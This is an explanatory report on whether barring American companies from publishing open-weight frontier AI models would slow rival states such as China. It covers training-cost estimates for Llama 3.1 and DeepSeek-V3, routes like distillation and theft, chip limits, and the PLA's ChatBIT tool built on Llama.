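# Open-weight frontier models and whether restricting them slows rival states

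## What a published model gives a rival state

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Amazon, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI publish such models. OpenAI and Anthropic, the American developers of ChatGPT and Claude, keep their strongest models on their own servers and sell access to them. A foreign army can download a published model as easily as a university can, so American officials and researchers have argued since 2023 over whether the United States should stop its companies from publishing their best models. Supporters of a restriction expect it to slow rival states, above all China. Its effect would depend partly on what the published file contains and partly on what the rival would use instead.

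### Weights, training and inference

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that uses them. The program converts text into numbers, combines these with the weights through multiplication and addition, and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. It repeats this to produce an answer.

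Training sets the model's weights. The developer has the model predict each next token in an enormous body of text, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Researchers count it in FLOP (floating-point operations), and developers price it in GPU-hours, each of which is one AI chip working for one hour. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, needs so much training compute that few organisations can afford to train one.

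Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples. It can adapt a finished model to a particular job or remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Inference is running the finished model to get answers. Each token of an answer requires another pass through the weights, so inference also needs chips.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and serves customers over the internet, so it can log their requests, refuse them or close an account. The developer of an open-weight model has no such control, because users have their own copy of the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that nobody can recall weights once they are public.

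Open-weight is a narrower term than open-source. Open-source software comes with everything needed to read, change and rebuild it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a study from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, observes that many supposedly open AI releases leave out the training data or the full code. Someone with such a model can use and alter it but could not rebuild it from scratch.

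Many releases also carry conditions. Amazon's licence for Ergo, its first in-house open-weight model, lets people modify and redistribute it under an acceptable-use policy, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Moonshot's licence for that model requires a separate agreement from any firm that sells it as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year. Such terms matter much less to a foreign military than to companies that can be sued, because the military can download the weights once they are online, whatever the licence says. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Meta's models were used in Chinese military work although the licence forbade it.

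### Who publishes the strongest models in late 2026

At the start of December 2026 the strongest open-weight model was Chinese, and the strongest models overall were American and closed. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) compared them on a composite of tests from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November, had 337, and Ergo, which Amazon published on 1 December, had 323, the best score of any American open-weight model. Other leading closed models include Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Most of the other capable open-weight models are also Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. The gap between Fable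 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro is proportionally larger on another Artificial Analysis index, where they scored 65 and 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*.

### What a state gains from a download

The most obvious gain is a working model that the state can run on machines it controls. Companies already pay for this. Business Today's *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model* relays Amazon's pitch that self-hosting protects prompts, code and data that a business would otherwise send to an outside provider. An intelligence service has more reason to worry, because a hosted American model would expose its questions to an American company that could also cut off its access. Staff can carry downloaded weights on a disk to a network with no internet connection. A trained engineer with the right machines can then start the model without much difficulty.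 Moonshot AI's download page, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, gives a short set of commands for running it as a local server. The server accepts requests in the format of OpenAI's own service, so software written for that service needs little change.

Anyone who downloads a model can also fine-tune it, and Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much a developer can add to an existing model. Moonshot started from its earlier Kimi K3, trained it further with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) across hundreds of fields, and replaced some of its layers with ones that need less computation. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives both models' scores on Agent Arena, a ranking that draws on how real users' tasks turn out. K3 scored 0.9% better than the average model, and K3.1 Pro scored 5.1% better than the average. Anyone who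 had K3's weights had the same starting point, though not Moonshot's data or engineers.

A rival state can also use a published model for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The new model picks up some of the original's ability for much less than it cost to develop the original. A developer that hosts a closed model can watch for suspicious volumes of questions and hide the model's intermediate reasoning. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic described stronger defences of this sort in October 2026. These defences don't work on a downloaded model. Whoever has the download can also read the probability the model assigned to every possible next token, which gives the new model more information to learn from than the finished text alone.

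Publishing a model also reveals its architecture, because the weights are useless without a description of how they fit together. Ergo, for instance, is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.1 trillion parameters. It uses only about 55 billion of them for each token, which makes it quicker and cheaper to run. This knowledge is most useful to a developer that has not yet built anything similar. Moonshot already publishes a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters and would probably learn little from Ergo. A release need not disclose the choice of training data or the record of failed experiments, which a competitor might value more.

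Finally, a state that downloads a model frees the chips it would have used to train one. It can use them for inference or to train a specialised model that nobody publishes. This should matter most where chips are scarce, as they are in China. Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, has allegedly postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, according to a Reuters report relayed by Tom's Hardware. But downloading a model frees chips only if the state would otherwise have trained a comparable one instead of downloading another.

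### What a download leaves out

A state needs chips to run a model it has downloaded. At the usual precision of two bytes per parameter, the 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro fill about 5.6 terabytes, and IT之家 puts a heavily compressed version at 1.4 terabytes. One copy of the compressed version would need eighteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the weights, and a large organisation would need many copies. Speed depends on hardware too. Amazon runs Ergo, whose weights anyone can download, at about 400 tokens a second on its Trainium3 chips and about 2,200 when it adds a second, specialised chip. Small models need much less hardware, and Hedlin points out that some run on a personal device.

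A published model also doesn't supply the data an army needs to adapt it. To make a general model good at sorting intercepted messages or predicting when an aircraft engine will fail, an army has to collect and label its own examples. The publisher may also have left out some training material on purpose. Moonshot says it removed cybersecurity material from the training of K3.1 Pro. On one of the company's internal tests, the published version solves 81% of the problems, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version, which is a fairly modest loss if the company's figures are right. A state with its own hacking teams could try to train the missing skill back in.

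A rival state also needs people and institutions that can install the model, test it on the intended task, connect it to databases and sensors, and persuade officers to rely on it only for the right things. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical study of release policy, allows for this by separating the date on which weights become public from the date on which a given actor can use them effectively. For a model as demanding as Kimi K3, effective use also requires other resources, such as computing power. Outsiders cannot easily observe how long a foreign military takes to start using a model effectively.

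A state needs chips, data, staff and integration whichever model it uses. If a lack of one of these is holding it back, releasing or restricting American models will make little difference.

### Four routes to a comparable model

A state that cannot download a particular American model has four main ways to get something similar.

- It can train one, or have its companies do so. This takes chips, data and experienced researchers, and it leaves the country with the ability to do it again.
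- It can steal one by copying the weights from the developer's servers. Theft yields the original and can reach models that the developer never meant to publish.
- It can distil one, by sending a closed model large numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. The result is usually an imitation with gaps, and the student model still takes chips to train.
- It can download one from another country. This costs almost nothing, but the timing and the quality are up to a foreign publisher.

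Commey also counts leaks, which work much like theft, and buying access to hosted models through intermediaries. A state that buys access can use a closed model, or distil it, without having the weights.

A restriction delays a state only until its next-best route succeeds. In Commey's model, an actor's waiting time is the time its fastest route would take. The delay ends when an adequate substitute arrives, meaning another model good enough for the same purpose. That purpose has to be specific, because a model good enough for finding flaws in software may not be good enough for breaking into a network without human help.

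If Washington had forbidden Amazon to publish Ergo, the ban would not have delayed China's access to a model of the same general capability. When Ergo came out, a Chinese ministry that wanted a strong model for its own servers could already have been running Kimi K3.1 Pro for almost four weeks, and Kimi scores higher on Raschka's comparison. The ban might have caused some delay on narrower tasks. In the results that Amazon (2026) published with the model, Ergo scores 65.4 to Kimi's 58.6 on a set of Amazon's own software problems, but 74.2 to Kimi's 77.9 on DeepSWE, another coding test.

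Claude Fable 5.2, by contrast, scored 31 points above the best model available for download. Publishing it would have given every state new capabilities, and keeping it closed withholds them until a rival catches up. The capability lag, which is the time a rival model takes to match another model's performance, was 64 days for Fable 5.2's predecessor on this one index.

A shortage of chips slows a state whether it trains its own model or distils one, and it limits how widely the state can run the result. Export controls on chips could therefore make withholding weights more effective than it would be alone, provided that no third country publishes a good substitute. Commey stresses that a restriction can delay defenders longer than the adversary, because a state agency may be able to get around it by theft or distillation, while a small security team defending a hospital usually cannot.

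### Three questions that the debate runs together

Arguments about open weights and China tend to slide between three separate questions:

1. Do American releases help a rival state?
2. Do the rival's own releases cause harm?
3. Should Americans use the rival's models?

A restriction on American publishers is meant to keep their releases from helping a rival state. Whether those releases do help depends, as in the Ergo case, on what substitutes the rival has and how long losing access would delay it.

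Harm from Chinese releases is a separate problem, because the people who misuse them may be criminals anywhere in the world and no limit on American companies would take Chinese weights off the internet. Hedlin fears that China will distribute less safe models worldwide, and links to an assessment of a Chinese model by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls it unclear how much extra risk open-weight models pose compared with closed ones.

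American use of Chinese models raises worries about dependence on a foreign supplier and about flaws or hidden behaviour in the weights. ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026) reports that an Amazon executive told CNBC that the company's cloud customers fear new rules could block Chinese models or force companies to disclose that they use them. Amazon offers Ergo as the domestic alternative. Its release gives American companies a way to avoid Chinese weights, but it also puts American weights within reach of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). These two effects need separate evidence. For example, a warning from the American intelligence community about Chinese models in American offices is not evidence that American models strengthen China.

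## The cost of training Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3

A state that cannot download an American model may be able to train its own, but one argument for withholding weights is that training would cost too much. If a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, publishing one gives a rival something it might never have paid for. Two models from 2024 can be used to test this argument because their developers disclosed enough for anyone to recalculate the training cost. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeek-V3 in December. DeepSeek-V3 was about as good as Llama 3.1 405B, and its training run took about one eleventh of the chip time.

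### What the cost estimates count

The most thorough early estimates come from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, most of whom worked at Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI. They selected 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. For as many of these as they could, they estimated the cost of the final training run in two ways.

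The study's preferred method starts from the purchase price of the chips, servers and network. This hardware loses value because newer chips do more for the same money, and the study assumes a loss of about 28% a year. The cost of each run is the value the hardware lost during the run, plus electricity. The simpler method multiplies the chip-hours by what a cloud company would have charged to rent the chips. Its cost estimates were about twice as high on average.

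By the preferred method, OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $40 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra $30 million. The cost of training frontier models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval: 2.0 to 2.9). On that trend, the largest run would cost about a billion dollars by the start of 2027. On average, chips made up 44% of the cost of a run, other server components 29%, networking between servers 17% and energy 9%.

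Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full development cost of four models, including experiments and staff. Research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total, hardware for 47% to 64%, and energy for 2% to 6%. They concluded that only a handful of large companies and government institutions could afford to work at this level, which would exclude universities but hardly China.

Cost estimates for the same training run can vary widely. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, quotes estimates from Stanford University's AI Index of $79 million for GPT-4 and $192 million for Gemini Ultra. The Gemini Ultra estimate is more than six times that of Cottier and colleagues, who expected their own estimates to be accurate only within a factor of three or four, or five for runs on Google's own chips. They also estimated that buying GPT-4's hardware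 would cost $800 million, twenty times the amount they attributed to the training run. So a claim that a model "cost hundreds of millions" may refer to a rental bill, a hardware purchase or a whole research programme.

Newer figures are higher. In *The price of the frontier*, the writer Dror Poleg charts Epoch's data up to July 2026 and finds that the cost of the most expensive training run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars. That is about a doubling each year, slightly slower than the earlier trend, though the underlying estimates are very uncertain.

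Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about $500 million of that going to the final training of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. A competitor that can learn from the results doesn't have to repeat all of that work, and Epoch points out that it could reproduce a model for a fraction of the original cost.

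### Llama 3.1 405B

A standard approximation gives the compute of a training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Predicting the token takes two, because the program multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For a mixture-of-experts model, the rule includes only the parameters active for each token. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, uses this form of the rule to compare open models.

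Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on 15.6 trillion tokens. At about six operations per parameter per token, that comes to 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which agrees with the 3.8 × 10²⁵ reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta used up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each performing between 380 and 430 trillion useful operations a second, depending on the stage of training. At 400 trillion, the training would take about 26 million GPU-hours.

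Meta's published total is 30.84 million GPU-hours, as listed on Microsoft's catalogue page *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*. The extra hours probably went to breakdowns and the later stages of training. Meta's engineers counted 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from the memory attached to them. The total is equivalent to about 78 days with all 16,384 chips running.

At $2 per GPU-hour, training the largest Llama 3.1 model costs $61.7 million. The AI Index estimate, which Taboga also quotes, is $170 million. Dividing that by Meta's GPU-hours gives about $5.50 an hour, so the estimates differ mostly in the price of renting a chip. Meta owned its chips and paid neither rate. Including the two smaller models it trained alongside the largest, the total is 39.3 million GPU-hours, or $79 million at $2 an hour.

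Part of the expense of training Llama 3.1 came from Meta's decision to use a dense model, in which every parameter helps process every token. Meta's team chose this design over a mixture-of-experts model to keep training stable. For the same reason, they used fairly simple methods after the main training run instead of more complicated reinforcement learning.

### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek made the opposite choice. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule gives 3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek reports that training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. Nvidia made the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules.

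| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | July 2024 | December 2024 |
| Total parameters | 405 billion | 671 billion |
| Active parameters per token | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Chips | up to 16,384 H100s | 2,048 H800s |
| GPU-hours | 30.84 million | 2.788 million |
| Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | $61.7 million | $5.6 million |

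DeepSeek-V3 cost less to train than Llama 3.1 but performed about as well or better on two tests. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, DeepSeek reports 88.5% for V3 and Meta reports 88.6% for Llama. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, V3 scored 59.1% and Llama 51.1%. The companies ran these tests themselves and may have set them up differently, so small differences in scores mean little.

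Nearly all of DeepSeek-V3's saving comes from using fewer active parameters. Llama 3.1 uses 10.9 times as many for each token, and it took 11.1 times as many GPU-hours to train on almost the same amount of text. Dividing compute by time gives about 330 trillion useful operations a second for each of DeepSeek's chips and about 340 trillion for each of Meta's, so DeepSeek's restricted chips did roughly as much work per hour as Meta's unrestricted ones.

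In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a large number of small sub-networks called experts. The model scores every expert for each token and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores, plus one or more shared experts that process every token. It can therefore store a lot of knowledge without using all of it each time. But some experts tend to receive too many tokens, which leaves others learning little and the chips that hold them idle. Earlier designs mostly penalised imbalance during training, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead added an adjustable number to each expert's score. After each training step, the software lowers this number slightly for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

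This design can run poorly on chips with slow connections, because the chips must constantly pass tokens to one another. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that lets a chip calculate and communicate at the same time, so it spends little time waiting. They also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which is faster and uses less memory. They say V3 was the first demonstration that this works for an extremely large model. Another technique compresses the information the model keeps about earlier text, mainly to make inference cheaper.

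Some analysts doubted DeepSeek's figures. Outsiders can count the parameters in the published weights and use the rule to relate GPU-hours to training tokens, but they cannot confirm the number of tokens. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used somewhat different standard formulas and predicted about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to DeepSeek's account. Its cost estimate was only $2.9 million because it assumed cheaper computing. The claimed hours are about what a competent team would need to train the model DeepSeek described, so a secret method or hidden cluster is not needed to explain this one run.

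American developers can also train models cheaply. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists 2.1 million H100 hours for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI with about 5 billion active parameters. At $2 an hour, that compute would cost $4.2 million.

### What the $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek's report puts the cost of training DeepSeek-V3 at $5.576 million. Of this, $5.328 million paid for the main training on 14.8 trillion tokens, $238,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle, and $10,000 for the final stage that turns it into an assistant. According to the report, the total excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data, so it would also exclude any failed attempts before the official run. During the official run, the team never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model.

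Because the sum is a hypothetical rental bill, it excludes salaries and chip purchases. It also appears to omit part of the model's training. In the final stage, DeepSeek taught V3 to reason by distilling another of its models, from the R1 series. DeepSeek lists 5,000 GPU-hours for this stage, which could hardly have covered training the R1-series model as well.

Estimates for other developers give a rough idea of the missing amounts. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the total computing used to develop a model is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final training run. Epoch's estimate of OpenAI's 2024 spending implies a factor of about ten, though that spending also covered research on later models. A cluster also needs servers and networking, and by Cottier and colleagues' multipliers it costs roughly twice as much as its chips alone. The table applies these factors to both models and assumes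 $30,000 per chip.

| What the sum includes | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Final run at $2 per GPU-hour | $62 million | $5.6 million |
| Final run and experiments, factor of 1.2 to 4 | $74–247 million | $7–22 million |
| Final run and all research, factor of 10 | $617 million | $56 million |
| Buying the cluster | about $1 billion | about $125 million |

The last row can't be added to the others, because a developer that owns its chips doesn't also rent them, and the cluster remains available for the next model. Salaries would be extra. If research staff made up 49% of the total, the top of the range that Cottier and colleagues found, including their pay would almost double the figures in the second and third rows. On these assumptions, developing V3 could have cost from about $10 million to somewhat over $100 million. A state without a cluster would first have had to raise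 the money to buy one.

DeepSeek disclosed more about the cost of turning V3 into R1, a reasoning model it published in January 2025. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed account that September. The cost appendix of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two runs on 512 H800s. The first took about 198 hours and produced R1-Zero, an experimental version. The second took about 80 hours and produced R1. Preparing examples for fine-tuning took another 5,000 GPU-hours. The total was about 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, the same figure as in the *Nature* account.

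This was the cost of training an existing model to reason step by step. R1 started from V3's weights, so the two sums total about $5.9 million, which still excludes research. The appendix also describes some of that research. DeepSeek first tried its method on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, using Nvidia's older A100 chips, and concluded from the experiment that the method was worth scaling up.

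R1's cost was not unusual for a Chinese company. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists another Chinese model, MiniMax-M1, whose reinforcement learning stage also used 512 H800s and cost about half a million dollars.

Investors initially treated the low figures as news about the whole industry. Taboga records that Nvidia's shares fell 17% between 24 and 27 January 2025, although he warns that companies were also reporting earnings at the time. Demand for AI chips did not fall over the next eighteen months.

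### Zuckerberg's case for publishing Llama

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the release of Llama 3.1 in an essay published the same day, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Much of the essay made a business case. He expected open models to overtake closed ones, just as the open operating system Linux had overtaken its commercial rivals. Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving one away cost it little revenue. It also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system.

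He also argued that closing American models would not keep them from China, because America's adversaries are good at espionage, the weights fit on a thumb drive and most technology companies have weak security. In his view, large companies and hostile states would end up with the best models, while start-ups, universities and small businesses went without. He thought the United States would do better to build a strong open ecosystem and have its leading companies work closely with the government and its allies, so that they could use each advance first.

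Zuckerberg's claim that a model fits on a thumb drive is only a slight exaggeration, since Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. But stealing weights is harder and less certain to succeed than downloading them for free, and poor security is at least as good a reason to guard the weights as to publish them. Zuckerberg also described China as a state with massive resources. He did not suggest that the cost of training would have kept it from building such a model, and DeepSeek confirmed that it would not when it released DeepSeek-V3 within five months.

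Meta made the release more useful to other developers by changing its licence. The programmer Simon Willison noted at the time that the new terms let developers use Llama's outputs to improve other models, which earlier licences had forbidden. Meta also compressed the 405-billion-parameter model so that it could run on a single server.

### What Chinese developers took from Llama

Critics of open release replied that Chinese companies were already building on Llama. Their best-known example was Yi-34B, which the Beijing start-up 01.AI released in November 2023. *The New York Times* reported in February 2024 that it used Llama's architecture, but 01.AI had trained its own weights and so still paid for the computing. DeepSeek went further in January 2025, when it published smaller models that it had made by taking the weights of Meta's Llama and of Qwen models and training them on R1's outputs.

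*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) traced activity on public software sites and found that Chinese developers had also adopted American open models extensively. Such counts show that people found the models useful, but they don't measure how long those people would have needed to find or make a substitute.

Anyone who wants an adapted model can save a lot by starting from open weights. AI Singapore, a national research programme, built a model for South-East Asian languages on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. *Buy versus Build an LLM* puts the computing for the adaptation at about 76,000 GPU-hours, or $152,000 at $2 an hour. Meta had used 7 million GPU-hours, worth $14 million, to train the original model, so the programme avoided about 99% of the computing. A Chinese ministry or military institute could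 have saved as much, and Llama was an obvious starting point as long as no Chinese model of similar quality was available.

DeepSeek could not have built V3 from Llama's weights, because the two models' architectures are too different, but it might have used Llama's published methods. Meta's paper describes in detail how the team filtered its training text, what proportions of code and mathematics it used, and how it kept thousands of chips working together. It also reports that leaving formatting marks in web text made the model worse. Other labs can use these findings without paying for the experiments behind them. The Llama team, in turn, used earlier work by DeepSeek as a model for part of its method for finding code and mathematics on the web.

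If DeepSeek did not depend on Llama, a ban on publishing Llama's weights would have left China without a comparable downloadable model for at most five months, until V3 or another substitute arrived. A ban on weights alone would also have left Meta free to publish the Llama paper, which may have been more valuable than the weights to a company able to train its own models.

### Money, skill and chips

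In March 2024 the Chinese government set its annual defence budget at 1.67 trillion yuan, about $230 billion. Meta's training run, priced at $2 per GPU-hour, comes to less than 0.03% of that. Buying a cluster the size of Meta's for about $1 billion would take less than half a percent. China did not need to use public money, because V3 came from a company attached to a hedge fund. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that "Money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips. He had an obvious interest in looser export controls, but these figures support his claim that money was not the problem.

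These costs would be more significant for a poorer state. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated Iran's military spending in 2024 at $7.9 billion. A cluster like Meta's would have cost about an eighth of that, and one like DeepSeek's less than 2%. A government could fund the smaller cluster if it made it a high enough priority.

Staying at the frontier costs far more than matching a model that someone has already built. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, including the cost of serving customers, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, so they could not easily cover such spending from sales. The Chinese state could help, but spending at that rate, about $40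 billion a year, would be a serious expense even for Beijing. A lack of money may therefore limit how fast China can improve on the best existing models, although it did not prevent a Chinese company from matching Llama.

It is harder to put a dollar figure on skill. V3 shows how much skill can save, and other runs show how little computing power achieves without it. The Swiss public institutions that built Apertus, a dense model with 70 billion parameters, used about 6 million hours on H200s, which are better chips than DeepSeek's. Their run took about twice V3's compute but did not produce a frontier model, in part because they used only training data they considered legally safe. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Elon Musk's company xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller competitors.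 Some observers suspect that xAI lacked methods its rivals had found through experiments.

Developers also need computing power for experiments that show how best to use it in the main training run. Meta first trained many small models, the largest with less than a three-thousandth of the final compute, and used the results to predict the best size for the large one. The prediction was 402 billion parameters, almost exactly the size Meta built. A team without chips for such experiments would have to guess the best size or copy another developer's choice.

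China clearly has teams with the skill to train large models. DeepSeek and MiniMax have them, and so does the search company Baidu, which trained ERNIE 4.5, a mixture-of-experts model with 47 billion active parameters, on 2,016 H800 GPUs. In 2024, skill was an advantage for China that partly made up for weaker hardware. A shortage of skill could be an obstacle for a state without an AI industry, and a published model helps such a state most, because the weights contain the results of work it could not have done itself.

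Chips limit China more than money or skill do, but how much depends on the size of the training run. The 2,048 H800s that trained V3 were a tiny share of the world's supply, which Epoch AI has since estimated at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Even Meta's 16,384 H100s would be less than 0.1 percent of that supply. Export controls would have to be almost perfect to stop a large country from acquiring a few thousand chips, and the H800 was legal to export to China when Nvidia designed it.

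At the speed it reached with V3, DeepSeek's cluster would have needed about 21 months to do the computing for Llama 3.1 405B. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have taken it almost five years, compared with about seven months on a cluster like Meta's. xAI's Grok-3 became the first model known to exceed that size in February 2025, and Epoch AI has projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. A developer limited to a few thousand older chips would therefore have to keep finding savings as large as DeepSeek's to stay close.

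The same chips must also run experiments and serve users, so a shortage means fewer experiments and slower learning before the final run begins. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* correctly takes V3 as proof that hardware controls cannot completely stop progress, but the controls can still slow it. DeepSeek had enough chips to train one model very efficiently, but its chief executive was still asking for more.

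Llama 3.1's value fell quickly. When Meta published the 405-billion-parameter model, Epoch AI ranked it third of the 67 models it tracked. The model now ranks 162nd of 240. A state that downloaded it in July 2024 had an excellent model for a few months, but would soon have wanted a newer one from Meta, DeepSeek or its own laboratories.

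## Chinese military use of open models

Chinese military researchers built a tool called ChatBIT on a much older and smaller version of Llama than the one Meta published in July 2024. ChatBIT became a standard example in American arguments for restricting open weights. Since then, the PLA has mostly named Chinese models in its published purchase requests. A ban on publishing Llama might have delayed the PLA by a few months in 2023, and a similar ban would probably delay it less today.

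### ChatBIT

Reuters reported on 1 November 2024 that six Chinese researchers had used Meta's Llama to build ChatBIT, an AI tool for military use (*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta’s Llama*, Dawn, 2024). Some of them worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. They wanted ChatBIT to gather and process intelligence and to answer questions accurately enough to inform operational decisions. In a paper from the first half of 2024, they said they would later explore using it for strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

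The researchers fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on 100,000 records of military dialogue. Cheung (2024) describes the main technique, low-rank adaptation, in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, a study for the Jamestown Foundation. This technique leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers that adjust the output of the model's layers, which takes far less memory than retraining the whole model.

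It also takes very little computing. If the average record had 500 tokens, the rule for training compute gives about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for one pass through the data. One H100 could do that in under three hours at the speed Meta's chips reached on Llama 3.1. Training the original model on a trillion tokens would have taken about 54,000 hours at the same speed. Downloading the model saved the researchers nearly all of that computing, but at $2 per GPU-hour it was worth only about $110,000, which the PLA could easily have paid. In early 2023, the download probably helped more by giving them a working model without having to assemble a team that could train one.

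It is not clear which version of Llama ChatBIT's developers used. Reuters identifies it as Llama 2, which Meta released publicly in July 2023. Cheung's description, which mentions a trillion training tokens and a February 2023 paper, fits the first Llama better. Meta gave the first Llama only to researchers who applied for it, but someone leaked the weights online within about a week. If ChatBIT's developers used that version, Meta's access restrictions did not keep it from them.

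ChatBIT's reported performance is less impressive than it sounds. According to Reuters, ChatBIT beat models about 90% as capable as GPT-4. Cheung identifies the competing model as Vicuna-13B, which academics had also built from Llama. Vicuna's developers had claimed that it reached about 90% of the quality of ChatGPT, which was then weaker than GPT-4, and they had used GPT-4 to judge the answers. ChatBIT won on BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference text. Answers from a model fine-tuned on military dialogue will tend to share more phrases with military reference answers, whether or not they are factually correct.

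In a more informative example from the paper, ChatBIT correctly described the work of the United States Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna did not. That would be a real improvement in a reference tool for analysts, but it is little evidence that ChatBIT could help a commander plan an operation. Reuters could not confirm the tool's capabilities, and the researchers did not say whether anyone had put it into service. Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. Her comparison is a little unfair because the researchers were only fine-tuning, but a dataset of that size is better suited to teaching a model military vocabulary than new abilities.

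Other Chinese defence groups were also experimenting with Llama, though all of this work was research. At the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), which builds military aircraft, a team used Llama 2 in a simulation of radar jamming. The model set the overall jamming strategy, and smaller programs trained by reinforcement learning adjusted it from moment to moment. Cheung reports that the combination raised the simulation's reward scores by about 25% to 31%. Researchers at the arms manufacturer NORINCO studied using Llama 2 to make simulated forces behave more realistically in training exercises.

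### What Meta's licence could enforce

Meta's terms prohibited using Llama for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". The company told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised. It also said the role of "a single, and outdated, version" of an American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI.

The Llama model behind ChatBIT was outdated. By November 2024, Meta's largest Llama had about thirty times as many parameters. But that larger model was just as easy to download, and the same licence was the only barrier to the PLA using it. Meta's reply was a reasonable response to alarm about ChatBIT, but it did little to address concern about the company's newer releases.

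Licences depend on courts and business relationships for enforcement. Meta could sue a company with assets in the United States, and a cloud provider could close the account of a customer who broke the terms. Meta also required any service with more than 700 million users to request a separate licence, which large companies have good reason to do. It had no such leverage over the Academy of Military Science, and was unlikely to persuade a Chinese court to enforce its terms against the PLA. Outsiders learned of ChatBIT only because the researchers wrote about it.

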